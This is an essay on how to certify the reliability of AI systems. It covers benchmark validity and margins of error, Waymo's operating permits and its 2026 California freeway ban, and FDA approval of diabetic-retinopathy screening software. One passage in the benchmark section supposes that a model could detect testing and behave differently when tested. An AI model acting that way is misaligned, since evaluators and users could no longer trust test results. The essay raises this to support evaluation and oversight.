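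The same work also shows that models can differ in ability even when they all answer the same questions correctly. The researchers took questions that the leading models of one half-year had all answered correctly, and gave AI judges only the correct solutions of newer models. The judges compared these solutions in pairs and predicted the newer models' ability on harder questions with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that gave every model the same estimate. The method failed in some periods, and it underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. Still, the results suggest that how a model reaches a correct answer can help predict its performance on other questions, which fits Lyons's example of adding 2 and 2 instead of multiplying them.

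### What task labels hide

A profile by task is useful only if each score measures the task it is named after, and some scores do so only loosely. For example, Artificial Analysis describes 25% of its Legal Index as work such as managing legal matters and drafting, but takes that score from AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 business tasks. It uses the same tasks to score building spreadsheets in its finance index and working with patient records in its healthcare index. That part of the Legal Index therefore measures how well a model handles business projects in general.

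Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability the test is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks had a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". In 61%, the ability combined several others. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

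Bean and colleagues work through GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its makers present it as a way to test reasoning, but a model also has to understand the text and do the arithmetic. To see what this can hide, suppose that two models fail at each step independently:

| | Reads correctly | Reasons correctly | Calculates correctly | Score | Score with a calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
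| Model C | 95% | 90% | 80% | 68.4% | 85.5% |
| Model D | 95% | 80% | 90% | 68.4% | 76.0% |

The benchmark does not distinguish the two models, although C reasons better and would be the better choice for anyone who can give it a calculator. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such component skills separately. They also warn that scores can depend on skills unrelated to the subject. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, and a model can lose marks for a correct answer in the wrong format.

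The choice of questions can also narrow what a label covers. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a school competition that does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues note that a model's score on AIME problems would not predict how it does with larger numbers. An accurate label for that score would be "competition mathematics" rather than "mathematics".

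### Rating questions by what they demand

An assessor can rate each question by the abilities it requires instead of grouping questions by benchmark. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for this. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A puzzle about which groups belong to which others might rate 4 for logic and 0 for understanding other minds.

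The scale for length addresses a common way of making benchmarks harder. If a model gets 95% of simple additions right, and its errors are independent, it will get all ten in a set right only about 60% of the time. A benchmark that gives credit only for a perfect set therefore looks much harder without requiring more advanced arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues also record how easy it is to guess the answer. A model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest will score about 70%.

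The team had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on. Many benchmarks require abilities that their labels do not mention. For example, a set of civil service examination questions that is supposed to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales. Some tests of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they cannot show how a model's performance changes as questions get harder.

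The researchers then tested 15 models. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, and it answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because it would do just as well at each level. Ability therefore depends less on the mix of questions than accuracy does. It also does not depend on which other models the researchers tested, whereas adding models can change the results of a factor analysis.

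Models have different profiles across these abilities, which an average would hide. Knowledge scores depended mainly on model size. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did better at logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds, though the result for understanding other minds is based on only about 300 questions.

To test whether the ratings predict success, the team trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor used a question's 18 ratings and its guessability to estimate the probability that the model would answer correctly. The AUC here measures how well the predictor separates questions the model gets right from questions it gets wrong. Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted and observed rates of success. The figures below are averages across models that give more weight to the more accurate ones.

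| Questions used to test the predictor | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

A predictor that used only the model's average accuracy would give every question the same estimate, so its AUC would be 0.5. A language model trained to predict success directly from a question's text did as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, with an AUC of 0.84, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. The ratings seem to capture something about difficulty that carries over from one kind of question to another.

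The predictions are less accurate on new benchmarks, and they worsened most for the reasoning models. An AUC of 0.75 means that, given one question a model gets right and one it gets wrong, the predictor puts them in the wrong order a quarter of the time. Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger drop for reasoning models partly to a lack of hard questions. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o1, already got 84% right. Current models are far stronger, so a certifier would need harder questions to find where these models begin to fail.

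A certifier could use the scales as the fixed list of permitted factors, because an assessor can rate a question before the model answers it. But the scales allow too many combinations to treat each one as a separate cell. Eighteen scales with six levels each allow about 100 trillion combinations, and the team had 16,108 questions. The predictor learns from similar combinations instead, so its estimate for a rare combination depends on assumptions that can be checked against only a few test results.

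### Accuracy on a benchmark and on similar questions

Whether an assessor reports an average or a profile, each score could mean either benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, or generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of questions like them. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of a longer publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, points out that evaluators often don't specify which one they are estimating.

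The difference affects the margin of error. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so let p_i be the probability that it answers question i correctly. For a test with n questions and m attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

- σ_w² / (nm) as an estimate of benchmark accuracy, and
- σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nm) as an estimate of generalised accuracy.

Here σ_w² is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which measures how inconsistent the model is on the same question, and σ_b² is the variance of p_i between questions. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on 140 of them and a 15% chance on the other 60. Its benchmark accuracy is 71%. With one attempt at each question, the 95% margin of error is about 3.7 points for benchmark accuracy and 6.3 for generalised accuracy. With ten attempts, the margin falls to 1.2 points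 for benchmark accuracy but only to 5.2 for generalised accuracy. Estimating the model's accuracy on other questions much more precisely would require a test with more questions.

Artificial Analysis runs 40 CritPt problems five times each, but the 200 attempts still cover only 40 problems. NIST evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In such a pair, one model is better on the benchmark's questions, but a buyer with other questions has no good evidence that it will be better on those.

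NIST shows that a generalised linear mixed model can narrow the margins further. In a simple version,

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = a_j + b_i

where a_j is the ability of model j and b_i is how easy question i is. The method treats the b_i as random draws from a common distribution, which has the same effect as partial pooling. The extra precision depends on whether that assumption and others fit the data.

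The method also separates two kinds of unreliability that an average combines. The tested models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Their results varied more from question to question on the table problems, while they more often changed their answers to the same question on the arguments. A user could get better results on the arguments by asking each question several times and taking the most common answer, provided the model is right more often than not. That would help less with a table problem that the model nearly always gets wrong.

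An assessor also cannot rely on human judgments of difficulty to divide the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Dividing the questions by subject was more useful, because chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics and biology questions.

Generalised accuracy has a clear meaning only if the test questions are a fair sample of some wider population. Bean and colleagues found that only about 17% of benchmarks used random sampling for even some of their questions. Many took at least some questions from convenient sources. Statisticians can still calculate a margin of error for such a test, but nobody can say exactly which other questions that margin applies to, and it may well not apply to a law firm's own questions.

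### Whether a test run is the same process as ordinary use

A test score also applies to ordinary use only if the model works the same way in both. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to identify the exact version of the system and the test conditions, including the system's settings, its tools and how much computation it may use. GPT-6 Astra's score of 53, for instance, was measured at its "max" setting. In AA-Briefcase, a model can take up to 500 steps on a task but has no internet access. A company that chooses a cheaper setting or connects the model to the web is using a different process type, which could be less or more reliable.

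Another difference arises when test questions leak into the training data. A model can then recall an answer instead of working it out, which does not help it with new questions. If a model has memorised a fifth of a test and gets 60% of the rest right, it will score 68%. Bean and colleagues report that models do significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, which probably means some of the original questions had leaked. Even without a leak, a popular benchmark can overstate reliability once developers have used it to choose their methods.

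Keeping questions secret helps prevent leaks, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check the questions for errors or irrelevant demands. Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench on 657 private tasks, and AILuminate has a hidden set of prompts and a practice set. HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf are not private.

Keeping the test questions secret does not help if a model detects when it is being tested and behaves differently when it does. Test runs and ordinary use would then belong to different process types, and more test questions of the same kind would not reveal the difference. A certifier can look for such a difference by checking a random sample of the model's answers to real requests. This is possible only once people are using the model, and someone has to establish the right answers.

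## Driverless cars: approval by operating conditions

A benchmark's questions and a user's own requests can differ in ways that nobody has listed. Regulators of driverless cars reduce this problem by approving a car only for a stated operating domain, a set of conditions such as certain roads, speeds and weather. In November 2026 California narrowed the domain of Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, although its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

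### How a permit divides driving

Engineers usually call the operating domain the "operational design domain". Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) gives California's legal definition as the domain in which a system "is designed to properly operate". The definition mentions geographic area, type of road, speed range, weather and time of day. The engineering association SAE International defines the term similarly in J3016, its standard on levels of automation. A Level 4 car, such as Waymo's, drives itself without supervision inside its domain, while a Level 5 car would have no such limits.

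California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits. The first two columns below come from a DMV press release (2021). The third comes from Waymo's statement, except for the area, which comes from CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

| | Cruise, 2021 | Waymo, 2021 | Waymo, before the 2026 ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Surface streets | Public roads | All types, including freeways |
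| Speed limit | Up to 30 mph | Up to 65 mph | Any |
| Weather | Light rain and light fog | Rain and light fog | Any, except widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Hours | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | No limit stated | Any |
| Place | Parts of San Francisco | Parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties | The Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California |

These permits limit the conditions in which a car may drive, but not the purpose of the trip. Waymo's permit covers both taxi rides and deliveries, whereas medical regulators approve software for a particular use.

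California DMV's 2026 regulations (*Order to Adopt*) require a manufacturer to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the domain. The manufacturer must apply again before it adds road types, areas or operating hours, drops a weather restriction, or raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph.

Most of these conditions make practical cells because the road, place and time of day can be checked with a map and a clock before the car sets off. Weather can change during a trip, so the manufacturer must also explain how the car recognises bad weather and how it responds, such as by making a controlled stop in a safe place.

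Limits on where a driverless car can operate may create hazards. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* recounts a Miami passenger's report that construction brought a Waymo to the edge of its area, where it braked hard and blocked the way onto a highway. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests designing high-stakes AI systems to work somewhat beyond their expected domain, and adds that a system may have difficulty detecting when it has reached the edge of that domain.

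### Why California barred Waymo from freeways

Waymo began driverless rides on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into work zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars to correct the software. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the recall report described cars entering closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. Freeway rides resumed in July.

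On November 5 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Its cars continued to drive on city streets.

The DMV barred Waymo from freeways because of observed conduct, especially its recurrence, rather than a crash rate. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into places where people were working. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV said the November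 incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions after similar incidents in May. The regulations set no crash-rate threshold for restricting a permit, and Waymo said the Route 101 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. Its crash rate per mile was falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

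The DMV restricted driverless driving on freeways, a category that does not match the failures exactly. It includes long stretches of freeway without construction and leaves out construction on city streets. But a ban on entering freeway work zones would have been hard to apply, because the cars would have had to recognise the very closures they had failed to recognise, whereas they can identify a freeway from a map.

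A narrower cell might work if the cars received the location of each closure. The regulations already allow emergency officials to send a company an electronic boundary, and the company must direct its cars out of the area within two minutes. Highway agencies could send planned closures in a similar way, but the cars would still have to handle unreported ones.

Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. It divided driving by road type when it restricted the permit, but by task when it specified the evidence it needs.

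Restricting the wider cell could also cause some crashes by moving trips from freeways to city streets, which usually have more crashes per mile. Whether the freeway ban reduces harm overall depends partly on Waymo's freeway crash rate, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison.

Waymo's good crash record and the DMV's order are compatible because they concern different failures on different roads. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions, and evidence. Waymo's best-known figure compares its injury-causing crashes with human drivers' crashes on surface streets. The DMV objected to cars entering closed freeway work zones, whether or not the cars hit anyone.

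### Comparing Waymo with human drivers on the same roads

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers.

Waymo calculates the human figure from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and weights each area's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. The result estimates how many crashes human drivers would have if they drove where Waymo does.

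The weighting matters because human crash rates vary so much between cities. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56, which are 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 71% lower in Phoenix. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would give a reduction of only 66%, while comparing its Phoenix cars with San Francisco drivers would give 92%.

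Averaging crash rates across road types can reverse a comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 on freeways, and drive equally far on each. Their average is 2.5. A driverless fleet that uses only city streets and has 3 crashes per million miles looks 20% worse than human drivers, although it is 25% better on the roads it uses. If the fleet then drives half its miles on freeways, with 1.5 crashes per million miles there, its average falls to 2.25. It now looks 10% better than human drivers overall, even though it is 50% worse on freeways.

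Waymo's comparison with human drivers does not match every driving condition. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. The human data also include drunk and distracted drivers. A comparison with only sober, attentive drivers would require those drivers' mileage, which public records do not include.

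The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo's cars, close to Waymo's own result. The reduction was 68% for all crashes that a person would normally report to the police.

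The two analyses agree less about individual cities. IIHS found that Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. By Waymo's count of injury crashes, San Francisco and Austin had larger reductions than Phoenix and Los Angeles. The two analyses cover different crashes and periods, and IIHS had only 64 driverless crashes across the four cities. The evidence for a large overall reduction is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which city had the largest reduction.

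Waymo may also have driven more than humans on slow streets, where crashes tend to be less severe. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. But these figures alone can't correct the comparison, because they are shares of crashes rather than of miles driven.

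### How rare failures limit dividing

The intervals used for small groups of X-rays work well when a model makes frequent errors, but road deaths are so rare that a company may drive millions of miles without one. Assessors then need to estimate how high the true death rate could still be.

Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record this good would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

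e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this to the death rate for human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. If one fatal crash occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

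Those distances apply to each cell that a certifier judges separately. Three types of road and four kinds of weather make 12 cells, which together would need 3.3 billion miles without a death. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close to the distance required for one cell. The company does not report a separate death rate because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

Serious-injury crashes, including fatal ones, are more common, but dividing them by city already reaches the limit. Waymo had none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta and reports a 100% reduction for each. Applying 3/n gives very different assurances:

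| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the upper bound is well below the human rate. In Austin, it is only slightly below, and it would be slightly above with the stricter two-sided 95% interval, whose upper limit is about 3.7/n. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars could have a higher rate than human drivers and still have had no serious-injury crash so far.

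A certifier could also divide the data by software release. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, partly because smaller groups would give less precise results. Strictly speaking, a new release may be a different process type, but a certifier who counted only that release's miles would have to start again after every major update. Combining releases is reasonable if each is at least as safe as the last, but a certifier can't tell that from the crash total.

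The mileage that California requires before deployment is far too small to establish a crash rate. A manufacturer of ordinary cars must test for at least 50,000 miles across its intended domain, or 25,000 miles when it applies to change the domain. At 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a typical human driver would have about an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. The DMV therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe, supported by engineering and test evidence.

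### Operational profiles and targeted tests

Certifiers can learn more from fewer miles by testing the situations where they expect failures. Software engineers have long studied how to choose such tests. They use an operational profile, a concept John Musa developed, which lists the kinds of demand a system will face and how often each occurs. The system's overall failure rate in use, θ, is the average of its failure rates on each kind of demand, θ_k, weighted by these frequencies.

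Freeway driving might consist mostly of steady traffic, with some congestion and an occasional closure. A change of permit alters the profile, or mix of driving conditions. California's ban removed freeway driving from Waymo's profile and probably increased the share of city driving.

Random testing draws cases according to the profile, so the share of failures directly estimates θ. Partition testing divides the possible cases into cells and runs a chosen number of tests in each. With n random tests, the chance of finding at least one failure is

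1 − (1 − θ)^n

With n_k tests in each cell, it is

1 − Π_k (1 − θ_k)^(n_k)

Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos found in 1984 that partition testing was often only slightly better than random testing at finding failures, even though it makes sure that no cell goes untested. Dick Hamlet and Ross Taylor reached a similar conclusion in 1990. For example, if a system fails 1% of tests by day and 3% by night, and meets each equally often, 50 random tests have a 63.6% chance of finding a failure. Running 25 by day and 25 by night raises that chance only to 63.7%.

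Partition testing can also do worse than random testing. With 40 of the 50 tests by day and 10 by night, the chance falls to about 51%. T. Y. Chen and Y. T. Yu later proved that partition testing never does worse than the same number of random tests if each cell's share of the tests matches its share of the profile.

Testing cell by cell does much better when failures are concentrated in a rare cell and the tester gives that cell extra tests. Suppose one freeway trip in 1,000 meets a construction closure, and a car wrongly enters one closure in ten. A thousand random trips have only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while fifty trips that all go through closures have a 99.5% chance. The most efficient cell would contain only failures, since one test would then be enough. Beebe's rule produces such cells, but only by sorting outputs that someone has already checked.

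The tester must know or suspect where the failures are. By November 2026, the DMV and Waymo had months of evidence about construction zones, so it makes sense for the DMV to ask for evidence about those zones specifically. Random testing is still useful for finding problems nobody has thought of and estimating how often a car will fail in ordinary use.

Results from targeted tests need reweighting before they can be used to estimate the failure rate across all trips. If a car enters five of 50 closures, its failure rate is 10% at closures but only about 1 in 10,000 across all freeway trips in this example. The overall rate is the right one for estimating the total number of incursions, but the rate at closures matters more for a construction crew, because every car that could endanger them has come to a closure.

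Counting closures instead of miles also makes the 3/n bound much easier to use. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, a company needs the car to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any. Many of these encounters could take place on freeways with a trained driver ready to take over, but they would have to include the different kinds of closure that cars meet in use, such as those at night or marked only by cones.

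The same approach requires a record of successful encounters. Pan and colleagues point out that calculating a failure rate requires both incident counts and exposure, the number of opportunities to fail. The dozen or more incursions in Waymo's recall report would mean a failure rate of about 12% if its cars had met 100 closures, but about 0.1% if they had met 10,000.

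## Eye-screening software: approval by intended use

Medical regulators approve software for an intended use rather than an operating domain. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system to give a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. It detects diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina and can cause blindness.

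### The trial behind IDx-DR

The FDA's decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, defines the intended use by four things:

- the users, who are "health care providers"
- the task, which is to "automatically detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy"
- the patients, who are "adults diagnosed with diabetes who have not been previously diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy"
- the equipment, a retinal camera called the Topcon NW400

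The label warns against using the software to look for other eye diseases or to diagnose diabetes. According to Drug Discovery and Development, the FDA also excluded pregnant patients because the disease can progress very quickly in pregnancy.

The maker, IDx, tested the software on the kind of patient the statement describes, enrolling 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed a retina before and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes for experts to grade.

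Both the software and the experts produced a result for 819 patients. Of these, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software found 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It cleared 556 of the other 621, so its specificity (the share of people without the condition whom a test clears) was 89.5%. The targets were 85.0% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. IDx had deliberately recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% after correcting for this.

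An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to a more demanding reference standard, photographs taken by newly trained staff and a less selective sample of patients. The laboratory figure was correct for the conditions tested, but those conditions did not match the intended use.

Most of the cases the software missed were the less dangerous ones. It found 37 of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight and 136 of the other 160 (85%). By contrast, the chest X-ray network that relied on drains did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

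The patient group in the statement also affects how often a positive result is correct. In the trial, 24% of patients had the disease, and 73% of positive results were correct. If only 12% had the disease, about 53% of positive results would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

### When the software cannot grade an image

A sensitivity figure usually leaves out patients for whom the software gives no result. In the IDx-DR trial, the software rejected the images of only 4% of the patients whom the experts could grade. Similar software has failed to give a result much more often in clinics.

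Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed nurses using Google's eye-screening system in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory, but it had learned from high-quality scans and rejected images below a set quality. In the clinics, nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day.

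IDx-DR itself had this problem at a German diabetes centre. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, used it on 1,716 patients without drops to widen their pupils. It rejected the images of 25.5% of them, and another 7.8% lacked the necessary photographs. Eye doctors found more than mild retinopathy in 313 patients, and the software's sensitivity depends on how an assessor counts the 130 of them who got no result:

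| Patients without a result | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Left out | 165 of 183 (90.2%) |
| Counted as missed | 165 of 313 (52.7%) |
| Counted as referred to an eye doctor | 295 of 313 (94.2%) |

The last row applies to a clinic that follows the label, which tells staff to retest or refer anyone without a result. The drawback is that the clinic would send 900 of the 1,716 patients to an eye doctor, 571 of them only because the software gave no result. A clinic whose patients rarely keep such appointments would be closer to the middle row.

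These results do not contradict the 2018 trial, in which 23.6% of patients needed drops before the software could give a result. The German centre used no drops. It also treated children and was a specialised hospital rather than a primary care practice. Much of its use of the software therefore fell outside the FDA's statement of intended use.

Software that rejects too few images can be worse. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) tested a different product, RetinaLyze, in 10 Danish general practices. Experts judged 18.6% of the images ungradable, but the software flagged none of them. Its sensitivity was 73.7% on all images and 80.0% when the ungradable ones were excluded. Both figures are very uncertain because only 19 images showed the disease. Still, a doctor who received a negative result based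 on a blurred photograph would have had no warning that the image was poor.

### Eye-screening devices in 2026

Newer devices fail less often. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three trials of AEYE-DS, which needs one photograph of each eye, while IDx-DR needs two. Its sensitivity was 92–93%, and it gave a result for more than 99% of patients, using drops when necessary. In a busy Israeli clinic that used no drops, it gave a result for 95.7% of 256 patients, according to AEYE Health's *New Real-World Data Shows AEYE-DS Autonomous AI Achieving a 96% Success Rate* (2026). Both reports come from the device's maker, although hospital researchers ran the clinic study.

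Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* listed three FDA-cleared systems in spring 2026: IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), EyeArt and AEYE-DS. In August, Revenio (2026) announced the clearance of a fourth, iPredict-DR, which works with Revenio's camera. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who work for a competitor, estimate that LumineticsCore and EyeArt are used in less than 0.1% of US screenings.

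Products approved for the same task can differ widely in reliability. Retinal Physician describes a comparison of eight European-approved systems, tested on about 200,000 screening visits in London. The systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of patients with no visible disease. Their sensitivity for disease that needed referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. A buyer can infer little from approval alone about how many unnecessary referrals a system will produce.

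One photograph can also serve more than one intended use. *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FDA cleared Dr Noon CVD, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from images from ordinary retinal cameras. Evidence that software can find retinopathy in such images does not show that it can predict heart disease, so each use needs its own trial.

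### How the FDA ties evidence to intended use

US regulations define a device's intended use as the objective intent of those legally responsible for its labelling. Regulators can infer this intent from labels, advertising and other statements. A maker therefore chooses the use, but must support it with evidence.

For retinal diagnostic software, the FDA requires clinical tests under the expected conditions of use. Makers must report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals, and measure how results vary between users and cameras. The label must describe the patients and clinics in the trial.

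IDx also planned subgroup comparisons in advance and found no significant effect of age, sex, race, ethnicity, blood sugar or trial site on sensitivity. But only 12 of the 819 patients were Asian. If the disease was as common among them as among the others, about three had it, far too few to estimate sensitivity. The intended use still covers Asian adults. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that makers of AI devices report results by characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity. Such reporting shows which subgroups had too few patients, but makers would need to test more patients to estimate sensitivity for those subgroups.

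Updates raise the question of when a changed device needs new evidence. IDx's 2018 application included a protocol defining how large a change would require a new submission. The evidence for later versions depended on what had changed:

- For a new user interface in 2021, Innolitics records a study of whether untrained staff could still take good photographs. The maker relied on the 2018 trial for accuracy.
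- For a later version of the software, Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* compares old and new. Sensitivity was 87.4% for the old version and 87.7% for the new, and specificity was 89.5% and 90.1%. The new version gave a result for slightly fewer patients, 95.2% instead of 96.4%.
- For a version with a handheld camera, the maker ran a new trial at eight primary care sites, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

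In the software comparison, the old version's figures are the same as in the 2018 trial, so the maker seems to have run the new version on the same patients' images. Using the same images isolates the effect of the update. But if developers had used those images to improve the software, the comparison would favour the new version, which is why Grote and colleagues would use a test set only once.

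Since December 2022, US law has also let makers get future changes approved in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a maker describes the changes and how it will test each one. It can then make them without a new application if it follows the plan. FDA guidance recommends that the changes keep the device within its intended use, so a plan could cover retraining a retinopathy detector but not turning it into a heart-risk calculator.

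### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar concept. Article 3 defines the intended purpose of an AI system as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider states this in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include medical software that needs an independent body's assessment under EU device law. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life but sets no number. The appropriate level depends partly on the intended purpose, so a system that refers patients to a specialist could have a lower specificity than one that selects them for surgery. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions and, where appropriate, give the system's performance for the groups of people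 it is intended to be used on.

Even when a provider states a narrow purpose, Article 9 requires it to consider the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. For eye-screening software, such misuse might include a clinic photographing patients in a bright room.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028. On either timetable, makers of eye-screening software do not have to meet these duties as of December 2026.

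The Act treats general-purpose models separately because they can perform many tasks. Since August 2025, their providers have had to document the models, give information to companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. None of these providers has to report an accuracy figure for each use under these rules. But a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, such as diagnosing patients, takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider.

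### Reliability in normal conditions

Peter Graham's account of justification supports this way of dividing a system. Graham holds that a process can acquire the function of producing true beliefs through natural selection or learning. He judges its reliability in normal conditions, meaning those in which it acquired the function. On this view, mistakes about photographs of knees would not count against IDx-DR, just as mistakes about cardboard cut-outs do not count against birds that recognise a parent by its red spot.

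Kelp (2019) defends a related view that a justified belief is the exercise of an ability and that abilities involve reliable processes. People usually judge an ability by how well it works in suitable conditions, so a good eye-screening system may fail on a blurred image, just as a good archer may miss in a gale.

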